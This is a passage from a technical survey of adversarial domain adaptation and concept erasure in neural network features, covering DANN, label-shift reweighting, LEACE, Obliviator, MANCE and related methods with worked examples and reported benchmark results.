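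An encoder that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 avoids the problem. The features still match exactly, and the positives of both domains lie above ½. Both encoders allow zero source error and keep the adversary at chance, so DANN's objective scores them equally. If training finds the better one, the reason is the network's architecture, its starting weights or some resemblance between the inputs.

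### When the domains have different proportions of positives

In that example, half the inputs in each domain were positive, so it was possible to match the features without doing harm. When the proportions differ between domains, matching the features exactly always does harm.

Suppose that 50 per cent of source inputs and 90 per cent of target inputs are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them labels the same fraction p of each domain positive. Its error is at least |p − 0.5| on the source and at least |p − 0.9| on the target, because the fraction it labels positive differs from the true fraction by those amounts. The two errors add up to at least 0.4 for any p. A classifier with no errors on the source has p = 0.5, so it gets at least 40 per cent of the target wrong.

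In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) ran tests on artificial data with these proportions. A network trained only on the source classified 89.4 per cent of the target correctly. DANN classified 59.1 per cent correctly, just below the argument's upper limit of 60 per cent.

The argument also shows how much domain information the features must keep. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of features. The rates of positive outputs can then differ by at most D, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4 − D. With equal samples from each domain, the best domain classifier is right (1 + D)/2 of the time. If the network makes no errors, D is at least 0.4 and this classifier is right at least 70 per cent of the time. The correct labels alone allow that accuracy, because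 guessing "target" for every positive and "source" for every negative is right for 90 per cent of the target and 50 per cent of the source. An adversary held to 50 per cent is therefore a sign that the network is making errors or that the adversary is missing domain information.

The same problem arises when suppressing a class of inputs. If 90 per cent of the agency's fake reviews are favourable and the company makes their features match those of genuine reviews that are half favourable, the network will classify only half of the fake ones as favourable. The company can avoid this by using a set of genuine reviews that is also 90 per cent favourable.

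Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and in bits it lies between 0 and 1. Writing d for its square root, they show that

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features do. The proof uses the fact that d obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the two domains' true labels is at most the sum of three steps: from the source labels to the classifier's source outputs, from there to its target outputs, and from there to the target labels. The outer steps are each at most the square root of an error rate. The middle step is at most d(features), because a classifier cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

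The bound holds for any amount of data, even if each domain has its own encoder, so it applies to ADDA too. But it is rather loose. For proportions of 50 and 90 per cent, the divergence between the labels is 0.147 bits, so matched features imply errors of at least 0.073, compared with 0.4 from the simple argument. In the example with swapped classes, the bound is 0 because the two domains have the same class proportions.

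### The same problem with digits

When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in the proportions of digits between the datasets. That is plausible, but ordinary overfitting may also contribute, because Ganin and colleagues had seen target accuracy fall late in training even without an adversary.

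Wu and colleagues provide better evidence because they deliberately varied the digit proportions. Their source data always contained all ten digits in equal proportions, and in some tests the target data contained only five of them.

| Transfer | Digits in target | Source only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% |
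| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% |

The adversary helped a lot when the target contained all ten digits, but did harm in three of four tests when it contained only five. With five digits, a classifier that was perfect on the source and whose source and target features matched exactly would assign half of the target examples to the five missing digits, so its accuracy on the target could not exceed 50 per cent.

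### Groups with different base rates

The argument becomes a theorem about fairness when two groups of people replace the domains. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the proportion of positives in each group). At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference. If parity is only approximate, the sum is at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap.

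Their test used the Adult census data, where the proportion of high earners differs by 19.7 points between men and women. They trained a network against an adversary on its last hidden layer, with increasing values of λ:

| λ | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
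| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

As Zhao and Gordon say, these results are consistent with their theory, but the theorem doesn't explain them. At λ = 5 it requires the errors to add up to at least 16.5 per cent, and without an adversary the network's errors already added up to 27.5 per cent. The theorem would matter more for a nearly perfect classifier. Raising λ to 5 removed most of the parity gap, cutting it by more than 15 points, and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Raising λ from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further.

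Overall error can also hide the loss of accuracy, because the theorem weights both groups equally, while overall error weights them by size. Suppose 5 per cent of people belong to a minority with a base rate of 60 per cent, and everyone else has a base rate of 20 per cent. A classifier could satisfy parity by making no errors on the majority and misclassifying 40 per cent of the minority, and its overall error would be only 2 per cent.

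All of this concerns demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that accuracy parity (equal error rates in both groups), like equalised odds, allows a perfect predictor whatever the base rates are. Error here means disagreement with the recorded labels, so if those labels reflect past discrimination, the user may want some of that disagreement.

### Giving the adversary the prediction as well

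One response is to match the features class by class. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose adversary receives the features multiplied by each of the task classifier's class probabilities. If the features are (2, 1) and the probabilities are 0.9 for favourable and 0.1 for unfavourable, the adversary receives (1.8, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.1). When the classifier is confident, the values for all but one class are close to zero, so the adversary in effect compares favourable reviews in one domain with favourable reviews in the other. The number of inputs to the adversary grows with the number of classes, so CDAN uses a random projection to reduce it when it exceeds 4,096.

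This assumes that the predictions on the target are mostly right. A variant therefore gives confident predictions more weight. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses the weight 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, the weight is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.5 for one split evenly between the classes, so the most doubtful examples still get three quarters of the weight of the most certain ones.

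CDAN cannot repair the example with swapped classes. Source and target inputs with the same feature get the same prediction, right or wrong, so the adversary's inputs match whenever the features do. The features also match whenever the adversary's inputs do, since adding up the blocks gives back the original features. At an exact match, CDAN therefore imposes the same condition as DANN. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the Jensen–Shannon bound to CDAN. Any advantage over DANN has to come from how training approaches the match. CDAN is still used, for example in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), which applies it to sound recordings from different devices and credits it with better alignment than DANN.

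An adversary that received the true labels of both domains would detect the swapped classes immediately, but it can still make the encoder discard good features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) shows this with cases in which one labelling rule holds everywhere and only the distribution of inputs changes. If complaints about kitchenware mention lids and complaints about books mention plots, the same rule could classify both correctly from the full text, yet a class-conditional adversary would push the encoder to hide the difference.

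### Reweighting the source

Another approach is to correct the source's class proportions before matching features. If the source is 50 per cent positive and the target 90 per cent, each source positive gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each negative a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then also 90 per cent positive, so its features can match the target's without forcing errors.

The target's proportions are unknown, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's mistakes on the source. Suppose the classifier outputs "positive" for 90 per cent of source positives and 20 per cent of source negatives, and for 83 per cent of the target. With weights w₊ and w₋, its output rates on the weighted source should equal those on the target:

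0.45 w₊ + 0.10 w₋ = 0.83

0.05 w₊ + 0.40 w₋ = 0.17

The solution is w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2. In practice, the method solves a constrained version of these equations after every pass through the data, because solving them exactly is unstable with finite samples. It then averages the result with the previous weights.

The equations are valid only if features have the same distribution within each class in both domains, an assumption called generalised label shift. The adversary is supposed to bring about something close to this condition, so the estimate can go wrong in a circular way. If the features already match with all weights at 1, the classifier outputs "positive" equally often in both domains, and the equations give weights of 1 again. In the example with swapped classes, the correct weights are already 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

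It still worked well in their experiments. They made the class proportions unequal by keeping only 30 per cent of the source examples from half of the classes. The digit results are averages over the transfers between MNIST and USPS, and VisDA tests transfer from synthetic to real images.

| Method | Digits | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 83.2% | 52.9% |
| DANN, estimated weights | 92.5% | 60.2% |
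| DANN, true weights | 94.5% | 62.1% |
| CDAN | 88.2% | 60.2% |
| CDAN, estimated weights | 93.2% | 65.8% |
| CDAN, true weights | 94.8% | 66.9% |

CDAN clearly handled unequal proportions better than DANN, but the weights improved its results too. Without weights, DANN's accuracy on the digits fell after a few passes through the data, whereas with weights it kept rising. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation for their falling curves. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best target accuracy reached at any point in training.

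Other papers estimate the weights differently. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) matches averages, and *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2020) uses optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance.

### Matching in one direction only

Wu and colleagues relax the match, requiring only that target features are nowhere more than r times as dense as source features. Setting r = 1 gives an exact match. With a larger r, source features must still be present wherever target features are, but some regions may contain many source inputs and few target ones. If a class makes up 50 per cent of source inputs and 90 per cent of target inputs, r must be at least 1.8 to allow a classifier without errors.

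One of their versions needs only a small change to DANN. In every batch it sorts the source examples by the adversary's output and keeps the fraction 1/r that look most like target examples. This version reached 99.9 per cent with r = 3 and r = 5 in the artificial test where DANN reached 59.1 per cent. It did equally well with r = 1.5, which is below the theoretical minimum, so training evidently didn't enforce the limit strictly. On the digits with r = 5, it beat both DANN and the source-only network in all four tests with missing digits, though in one test it beat the source-only network by little more than a point. With all ten digits present, it was better than DANN from MNIST to USPS and six points worse from USPS to MNIST.

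The user has to choose r without knowing the target's proportions. If r is too small, the old problem returns, and if it is too large, the guarantee weakens because r multiplies the source error. The guarantee also needs the domains to overlap. In the simplest case, the target inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label and some inputs that also occur in the source. For example, medium-sized cats and dogs could link a source of small animals to a target of large ones. The swapped example has no overlap, and its bad encoder satisfies the relaxed condition even with r = 1. Wu and colleagues write that guaranteeing the right alignment "remains an open question". *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that adaptation is impossible without overlap or some other assumption about things nobody can observe.

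Reweighting and relaxed matching address poor transfer by letting the features keep some information about the domain. This is a defect when the goal is to hide an attribute such as gender, because the features would keep some information about that too.

### DANN against plain training

Domain adaptation assumes unlabelled data from the target domain. In domain generalisation, the network trains on several labelled domains and has to work on one it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine domain generalisation methods on seven image datasets. In their testbed, DomainBed, every method used the same networks and had the same number of attempts to find good settings. The study trained 45,900 networks. The baseline was plain training on the pooled data. The class-conditional DANN used true labels, which are available for every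 training domain.

| Data used to choose settings | Plain training | DANN | Class-conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| One training domain left out at a time | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Neither adversary beat plain training on average, and no method beat it by more than one point. DANN did better on some datasets and worse on others. Part of its deficit in the middle row comes from rotated MNIST digits, where it averaged 89.1 per cent with large variation between repeats, while plain training averaged 98.0 with little variation. These results suggest that features which match across the training domains don't necessarily match on a new one. They don't contradict DANN's gains in adaptation, because the networks here never saw the test domain.

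*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing complete invariance on CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, could make it forget useful features that it learned from many domains. The paper hypothesizes that a network must represent the domain well before it can separate the domain from the class.

### Removing domain-specific features by gradient ascent

Some newer methods find the parts of a network that respond to the domain and change only those. *DomainDrop* (2023) uses a domain classifier to find channels (single feature maps within a layer) whose activations are unstable across domains, and drops them during training. In *Unlearning During Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues instead use gradient ascent, which changes weights to increase the loss on chosen examples. They report average gains of up to 3.0 points from adding this to fifteen existing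 methods.

Papernotes' *Unlearning During Training*, an online summary of the paper, describes three steps after each pass through the data:

1. Estimate how much each training example changes the weights and how much it helps on validation data. Select those that change a lot and help little.
2. Measure how much each channel's activation varies within each domain. Select the channels for which this variance differs most between domains.
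3. Perform gradient ascent on the selected examples, changing only the weights of the selected channels.

For example, the second step does not select a channel that responds to the edges of hair if its activation varies as much among cartoons as among photographs. But it would also miss a channel that is always near 0 for photographs and near 5 for sketches, with the same small variance in both. Such a channel reveals the domain completely, and an adversary would find it at once.

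The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The table compares the accuracies that Papernotes gives with those for plain training in DomainBed six years earlier.

| Dataset | Plain training, 2020 | Plain training, 2026 | With gradient ascent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 41.7% | 44.2% |
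| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method only matched the older baseline, and on Terra Incognita it remained three points below it. Different settings may explain this, but an improvement of two or three points over a weaker baseline is modest evidence.

The ablation results are more useful to anyone who wants to suppress some inputs and spare the rest. Accuracy on PACS rose only when the method restricted gradient ascent to both selected examples and selected channels. Ascent on the selected examples in all channels lowered accuracy from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent, and ascent on all examples in the selected channels lowered it to 76.7 per cent.

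## 2020 to 2026: erasing an attribute from finished features

The adversarial methods described so far change the encoder's weights. Many people who use a large pretrained model cannot retrain it, but they can edit the features it produces. They run the encoder on labelled examples, fit a function called an eraser to its features, and apply the eraser to every new feature vector before any classifier receives it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals that share the features of chest X-rays instead of the images. The features should help other hospitals detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube.

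The frozen encoder also removes one cause of leakage, because a classifier trained on finished features cannot lag behind it.

### Deleting directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP, which is the method that Kumar and colleagues later tested. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features. Call its weights w.
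2. Subtract from every feature vector its component along w. The classifier's score is now the same for every input.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited features and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

For an attribute with two values, each round deletes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because the best direction for telling two groups apart is usually not the direction in which their averages differ. Suppose each review has two uncorrelated features, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 4 over all reviews. Kitchen reviews average 1 higher than book reviews on each feature. A least-squares classifier gives the first feature four times the weight of the second, because the second varies more for reasons unrelated to the shop. Deleting the direction (4, 1) reduces the distance between the two averages from 1.41 to 0.73, so another linear classifier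 can still detect the shop. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which also removes all other information in the features.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead proposes deleting the direction from one average to the other, which is (1, 1) in this example. The two averages coincide after a single projection. On word vectors, this method hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP scored better on one measure of gender bias.

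Another approach turns the problem back into a contest. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), a linear classifier with weights θ competes against a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(z, θ · Px)

Here x is a feature vector and z its attribute. The training resembles that of a DANN, except that the adversary is linear and the projection P replaces the encoder. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes gradient steps awkward. The relaxed version, R-LACE, therefore lets P be a weighted average of projections during training and converts it to a true projection at the end. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the same adversarial training after mapping the features through a kernel.

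### Making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the exact condition under which linear classifiers cannot recover an attribute, and a formula that meets it without repeated projections or an adversarial contest. They define features as linearly guarding an attribute if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error. They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average feature vector, or equivalently when every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.

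If all groups have the same average feature vector, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the group's average feature vector, which is the same for every group. A constant predictor that always gives this prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is non-zero at the best constant predictor, so some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

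The eraser itself, called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average feature vector. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. The formula thus centres and whitens a feature vector, finds the part correlated with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

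For an attribute with two values, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ)

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages and w is the direction of the least-squares classifier. In the example with two features,

r(x) = x − (0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂)(1, 1)

LEACE uses the classifier's direction (4, 1) to calculate how far to move a review, but moves it along the line (1, 1) between the averages. The next table compares the methods on this example.

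| Eraser | Distance between averages | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 5.00 |
| Deleting the line between averages | 0 | 2.50 |
| LEACE | 0 | 1.60 |

Of all erasers that add a constant to a linear function of the features and make the averages equal, LEACE changes the features least, as measured by mean squared change. The same formula still gives the smallest change however the user weights the features, for example if changes to the first feature count ten times as much as changes to the second. But the smallest change may not do the least harm to a particular task, because the formula does not depend on the task.

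### What a linear guarantee leaves readable

A single feature might be −1 or 1 with equal probability in group 0, and −3 or 3 with equal probability in group 1. Its average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, and LEACE's guarantee holds. If the groups are equally common, the best constant predictor of the group has a cross-entropy of 0.693, and no linear predictor can do better.

However, a classifier that outputs "group 1" whenever the feature is above 2 is right 75 per cent of the time, on all of group 0 and half of group 1. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy is not a convex loss. With x − 2 as the score, the cross-entropy loss is 1.42, mostly because the classifier is confidently wrong about every −3. A classifier that outputs "group 1" whenever the absolute value of the feature is above 2 is right every time.

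The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. New data will have slightly different averages, so a linear probe may succeed on it. He and colleagues point out that testing LEACE with a linear probe on the data used to fit it is pointless, because the probe must fail.

A less obvious problem arises when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 per cent of patients without one, and that erasure leaves a feature with these values:

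| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −3 |
| Collapsed lung | 5 | 2 |

The feature averages 1 both for patients with a tube and for patients without one, so it linearly guards the tube. But a tube lowers the value by 3 for either diagnosis, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the feature whether the patient has a tube.

He and colleagues prove that an eraser can't equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear information about the diagnosis. If the averages are equal within each diagnosis, the overall averages can differ only because the groups contain different proportions of collapsed lungs. That difference is 0.6 times the difference between the feature's averages for the two diagnoses, so it is 0 only if the feature has the same average for both.

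Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis but leaves in place any information about the tube that comes from the diagnosis itself. This is a linear counterpart of giving an adversary the true task label. They tested both erasers on face photographs, with features from four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, and on chest X-rays, with features from three models. After LEACE, the features from all four vision models still contained information about the attribute among images with the same task label. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE regained most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost, and its leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

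### Matching whole distributions

To stop every probe, an eraser must give the groups the same distribution of features, and equal averages are only part of that. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the idea of a projection but choose it with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which earlier researchers had used in domain adaptation. Their method, LEOPARD, minimises

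MMD²(Px for group 0, Px for group 1) + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖²

where P = UUᵀ and U has r columns. The second term keeps P close to a true projection, and a final step makes it exact. The number r sets how many dimensions survive. Training needs no adversary. The method is least effective at removing strong linear signals, so an improved version applies a form of LEACE first.

Bringing the MMD to 0 for the whole population would protect the attribute from every probe, but finite batches are not enough to confirm that it is 0. LEOPARD also assumes that the information about the attribute occupies a linear subspace, which is a limitation for the feature with values ±1 and ±3. The MMD detects the difference between the groups, but a projection can only keep or delete the feature, and deleting it also removes the sign, which is unrelated to the group.

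Obliviator, introduced by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaces the projection with a small neural network. It measures leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. The HSIC adds up the squared covariances between functions of the features and functions of the attribute, for a large family of smooth functions defined by kernels. In the example, the feature x has zero covariance with the group, but x² does not, since it is 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1. For suitable kernels, the HSIC of a population is 0 exactly when the features and the attribute are independent. A sample of n examples gives the estimate

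HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

where K contains the similarities between the examples' features, L the similarities between their attributes, and H subtracts averages.

The network learns to minimise

HSIC(h, z) − τ₁ · HSIC(h, x) − τ₂ · HSIC(h, x′) − τ₃ · HSIC(h, y)

where h is its output, z the attribute, x the original features, x′ the output of the previous round and y the task label. The last term is optional. Akbari and colleagues alternate this training with a second step, which solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of h that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

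HSIC replaces the trained adversary: its formula covers every function in the family at once, so no classifier has to search for the best one. This goes further than earlier kernel methods, which erased an attribute linearly after mapping the features through one kernel, so nonlinear classifiers in the same space could still recover it. But the network's training can still stop at a poor solution, and Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is an open problem.

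### Following a classifier's gradient

Other erasers keep the opponent and retrain it from scratch as the features change. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) works like INLP with a non-linear classifier. It repeatedly trains a neural network to predict the attribute, then uses the network's gradient to move each feature vector towards the boundary where the prediction is 50 per cent. Because the gradient differs between inputs, the method does not have to delete a whole dimension in every round.

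Moving features wherever a classifier's gradient points may damage other information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that natural feature vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less harm. Their method runs for 60 rounds:

1. Every eighth round, train a new neural classifier to predict the attribute from the edited features.
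2. For each feature vector, compute the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and estimate the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Subtract from the vector a multiple of its component along the resulting direction. The multiple is as large as it can be without exceeding 64 or moving the vector by more than a tenth of its average distance from those neighbours.

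A variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances and covariances differ most. The feature with values ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other has variances of 1 and 9, so this step would delete it.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on features from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The attributes they erased were gender in biographies, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) and the safety of responses. For each attribute, they measured the damage to a related "control" property, such as profession for gender. The table shows how many percentage points above guessing a new neural probe scored on average when erasers could lower accuracy on the control property by at most 1 or 5 points.

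| Eraser | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | Leakage, loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Iskander and colleagues | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Each average covers only the combinations of model and attribute where the eraser stayed within the limit. MANCE++ stayed within the stricter limit in 33 of 39 combinations and within the looser one in 38. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain because a second table in the same paper shows it within the one-point limit in only 13 combinations, with no leakage in those, which is inconsistent with an average of 4.3 points over all 39.

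Gender was the hardest of the three attributes to erase without damaging the control. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5 points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe's accuracy to within half a point of guessing for 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so for none.

MANCE++ left much less information that this probe could detect than LEACE did, but the results look better than they would in use, for two reasons. Avitan and colleagues chose each eraser's best round by its results on the test data. Their probe was also a small neural network, like the classifier that guided the erasure, so another kind of probe might detect more. They present the method as empirical, without a guarantee.

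The evidence for the curved surface is also indirect, because the version without it changed two things. It removed the restriction to the surface, and it used one step size for every input instead of a limit that depends on the neighbours. Leakage under the one-point limit was 5.7 points, and the eraser stayed within that limit in only 20 combinations, but either change could explain these worse results.

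### Keeping everything except the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to an idea from Fader Networks and from Moyer and colleagues, which is to give the attribute to a decoder. A small network turns each feature vector x into a code, and a decoder reconstructs x from the code and the attribute. Both networks minimise

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · HSIC(code, attribute)

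In Moyer and colleagues' method, the code can leave out the attribute. The method has no adversary because both networks minimise the same loss.

For the feature with values ±1 and ±3, the ideal code is the sign. The sign is independent of the group, and a decoder given both can reconstruct the feature exactly. This code therefore hides the group and keeps everything else, whereas LEACE left the group fully readable and LEOPARD would have to delete the feature.

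The general result starts from an identity. If the code h is computed from x without added noise and is independent of the attribute z, then

I(x; h) = H(x|z) − H(x|h, z)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains once the code and the attribute are known. Perfect reconstruction makes this term 0, so the code holds as much information about x as any such code could. In the example, that maximum is log 2, the entropy of the sign.

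Simai and colleagues call this "perfect nonlinear guardedness". Their theorem assumes that the attribute and some other content together determine the features, that both can be recovered from the features, and that the other content is independent of the attribute. It also assumes perfect reconstruction and a code that is independent of the attribute in the whole population. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that the code loses only information about the attribute. Because the theorem assumes the code's independence, experiments are still needed to test whether training achieves it.

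The assumption that the other content is independent of the attribute fails for biographies, because some professions employ many more women than others. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such associations on artificial data, where they could vary how strongly one part of the content depended on the attribute. Probes predicted the attribute at close to chance accuracy at every strength of association. As the association grew stronger, the associated part gradually disappeared from the code, while the unrelated parts remained almost intact.

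### How much of the task survives

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of nearly 400,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The aim is to erase gender and keep profession. Before erasure, a probe on features from the language model BERT recovers gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy and profession with about 80 per cent. Always guessing "male" would be right about 54 per cent of the time.

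In Saillenfest and Lemberger's own test, LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered gender accuracy to 55.9 per cent, about two points above guessing, and profession accuracy to 65.5 per cent. With only 50 dimensions, both were 54.1 per cent. This removed most of the remaining gap between gender accuracy and guessing, but lowered profession accuracy by more than eleven points.

Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on features from four language models. The range given for Obliviator runs from its result without profession labels to its result with them.

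| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Although it never used profession labels, the autoencoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage. This is probably because reconstruction penalises the loss of any information that changes the features, whereas the terms in Obliviator's objective can be large even when the network has dropped weaker signals. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so an ordinary run would probably do somewhat worse. The Llama features still revealed gender about nine percentage points more often than guessing would. Simai and colleagues did not compare their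 method with MANCE.

LEOPARD did less well at erasing race from tweets. Before erasure, a probe recovered race with 88.0 per cent accuracy from features that a network had learned for sentiment. LEOPARD lowered the probe's accuracy to 57.2 per cent, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8 to 70.2 per cent. Two earlier non-linear erasers lowered the accuracy on race to 53.7 per cent and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9 per cent. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to LEOPARD's projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove an attribute that the features encode non-linearly.

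How much useful information is lost in erasure also depends on the data used to fit the eraser. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated in a set of tweets. In the most skewed version, 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African-American English. They ran Obliviator without sentiment labels until a probe's accuracy in predicting race fell to 55 per cent.

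| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasing race lowered the sentiment score by less than a point when the data were balanced, but it removed most of the useful information about sentiment when the skew was strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute this loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the features depend on each other. Some loss is also unavoidable in skewed data, because a feature that reveals sentiment reveals race too. It is therefore better to balance the attribute against the task before fitting an eraser, if there are enough examples.

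### Probes that fail for the wrong reason

Methods that replace the adversary with a formula still need to be tested with several kinds of probe. Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of Obliviator that used a deeper network and a single round of training. Neural probes did no better than chance at predicting gender from its output, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was right about 80 per cent of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions with Obliviator's second step, the neural probes reached a similar accuracy. The original output had therefore contained the information, but in a form that made the neural probes hard to train. For this reason, their main experiments report the highest accuracy from three neural probes and seven support vector machines.

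Simai and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. After erasure, a four-layer neural probe predicted race from tweets with 52.9 per cent accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3 per cent. Guessing would have been right half the time.

They also tested independence without training a probe. They computed the HSIC between the code and race on tweets not used in training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times and computed it again each time. If the real value is higher than about 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size:

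| Tweets per sample | BERT features | Erased code, mention task | Erased code, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 rejected | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 rejected | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 rejected | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the code were independent of race, the test would reject independence in about one sample in 20, whatever the sample size. So some dependence on race remained, but it was so weak that detecting it took thousands of tweets, and the same code would have passed the test with samples of 1,000.

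### Edited features, unchanged weights

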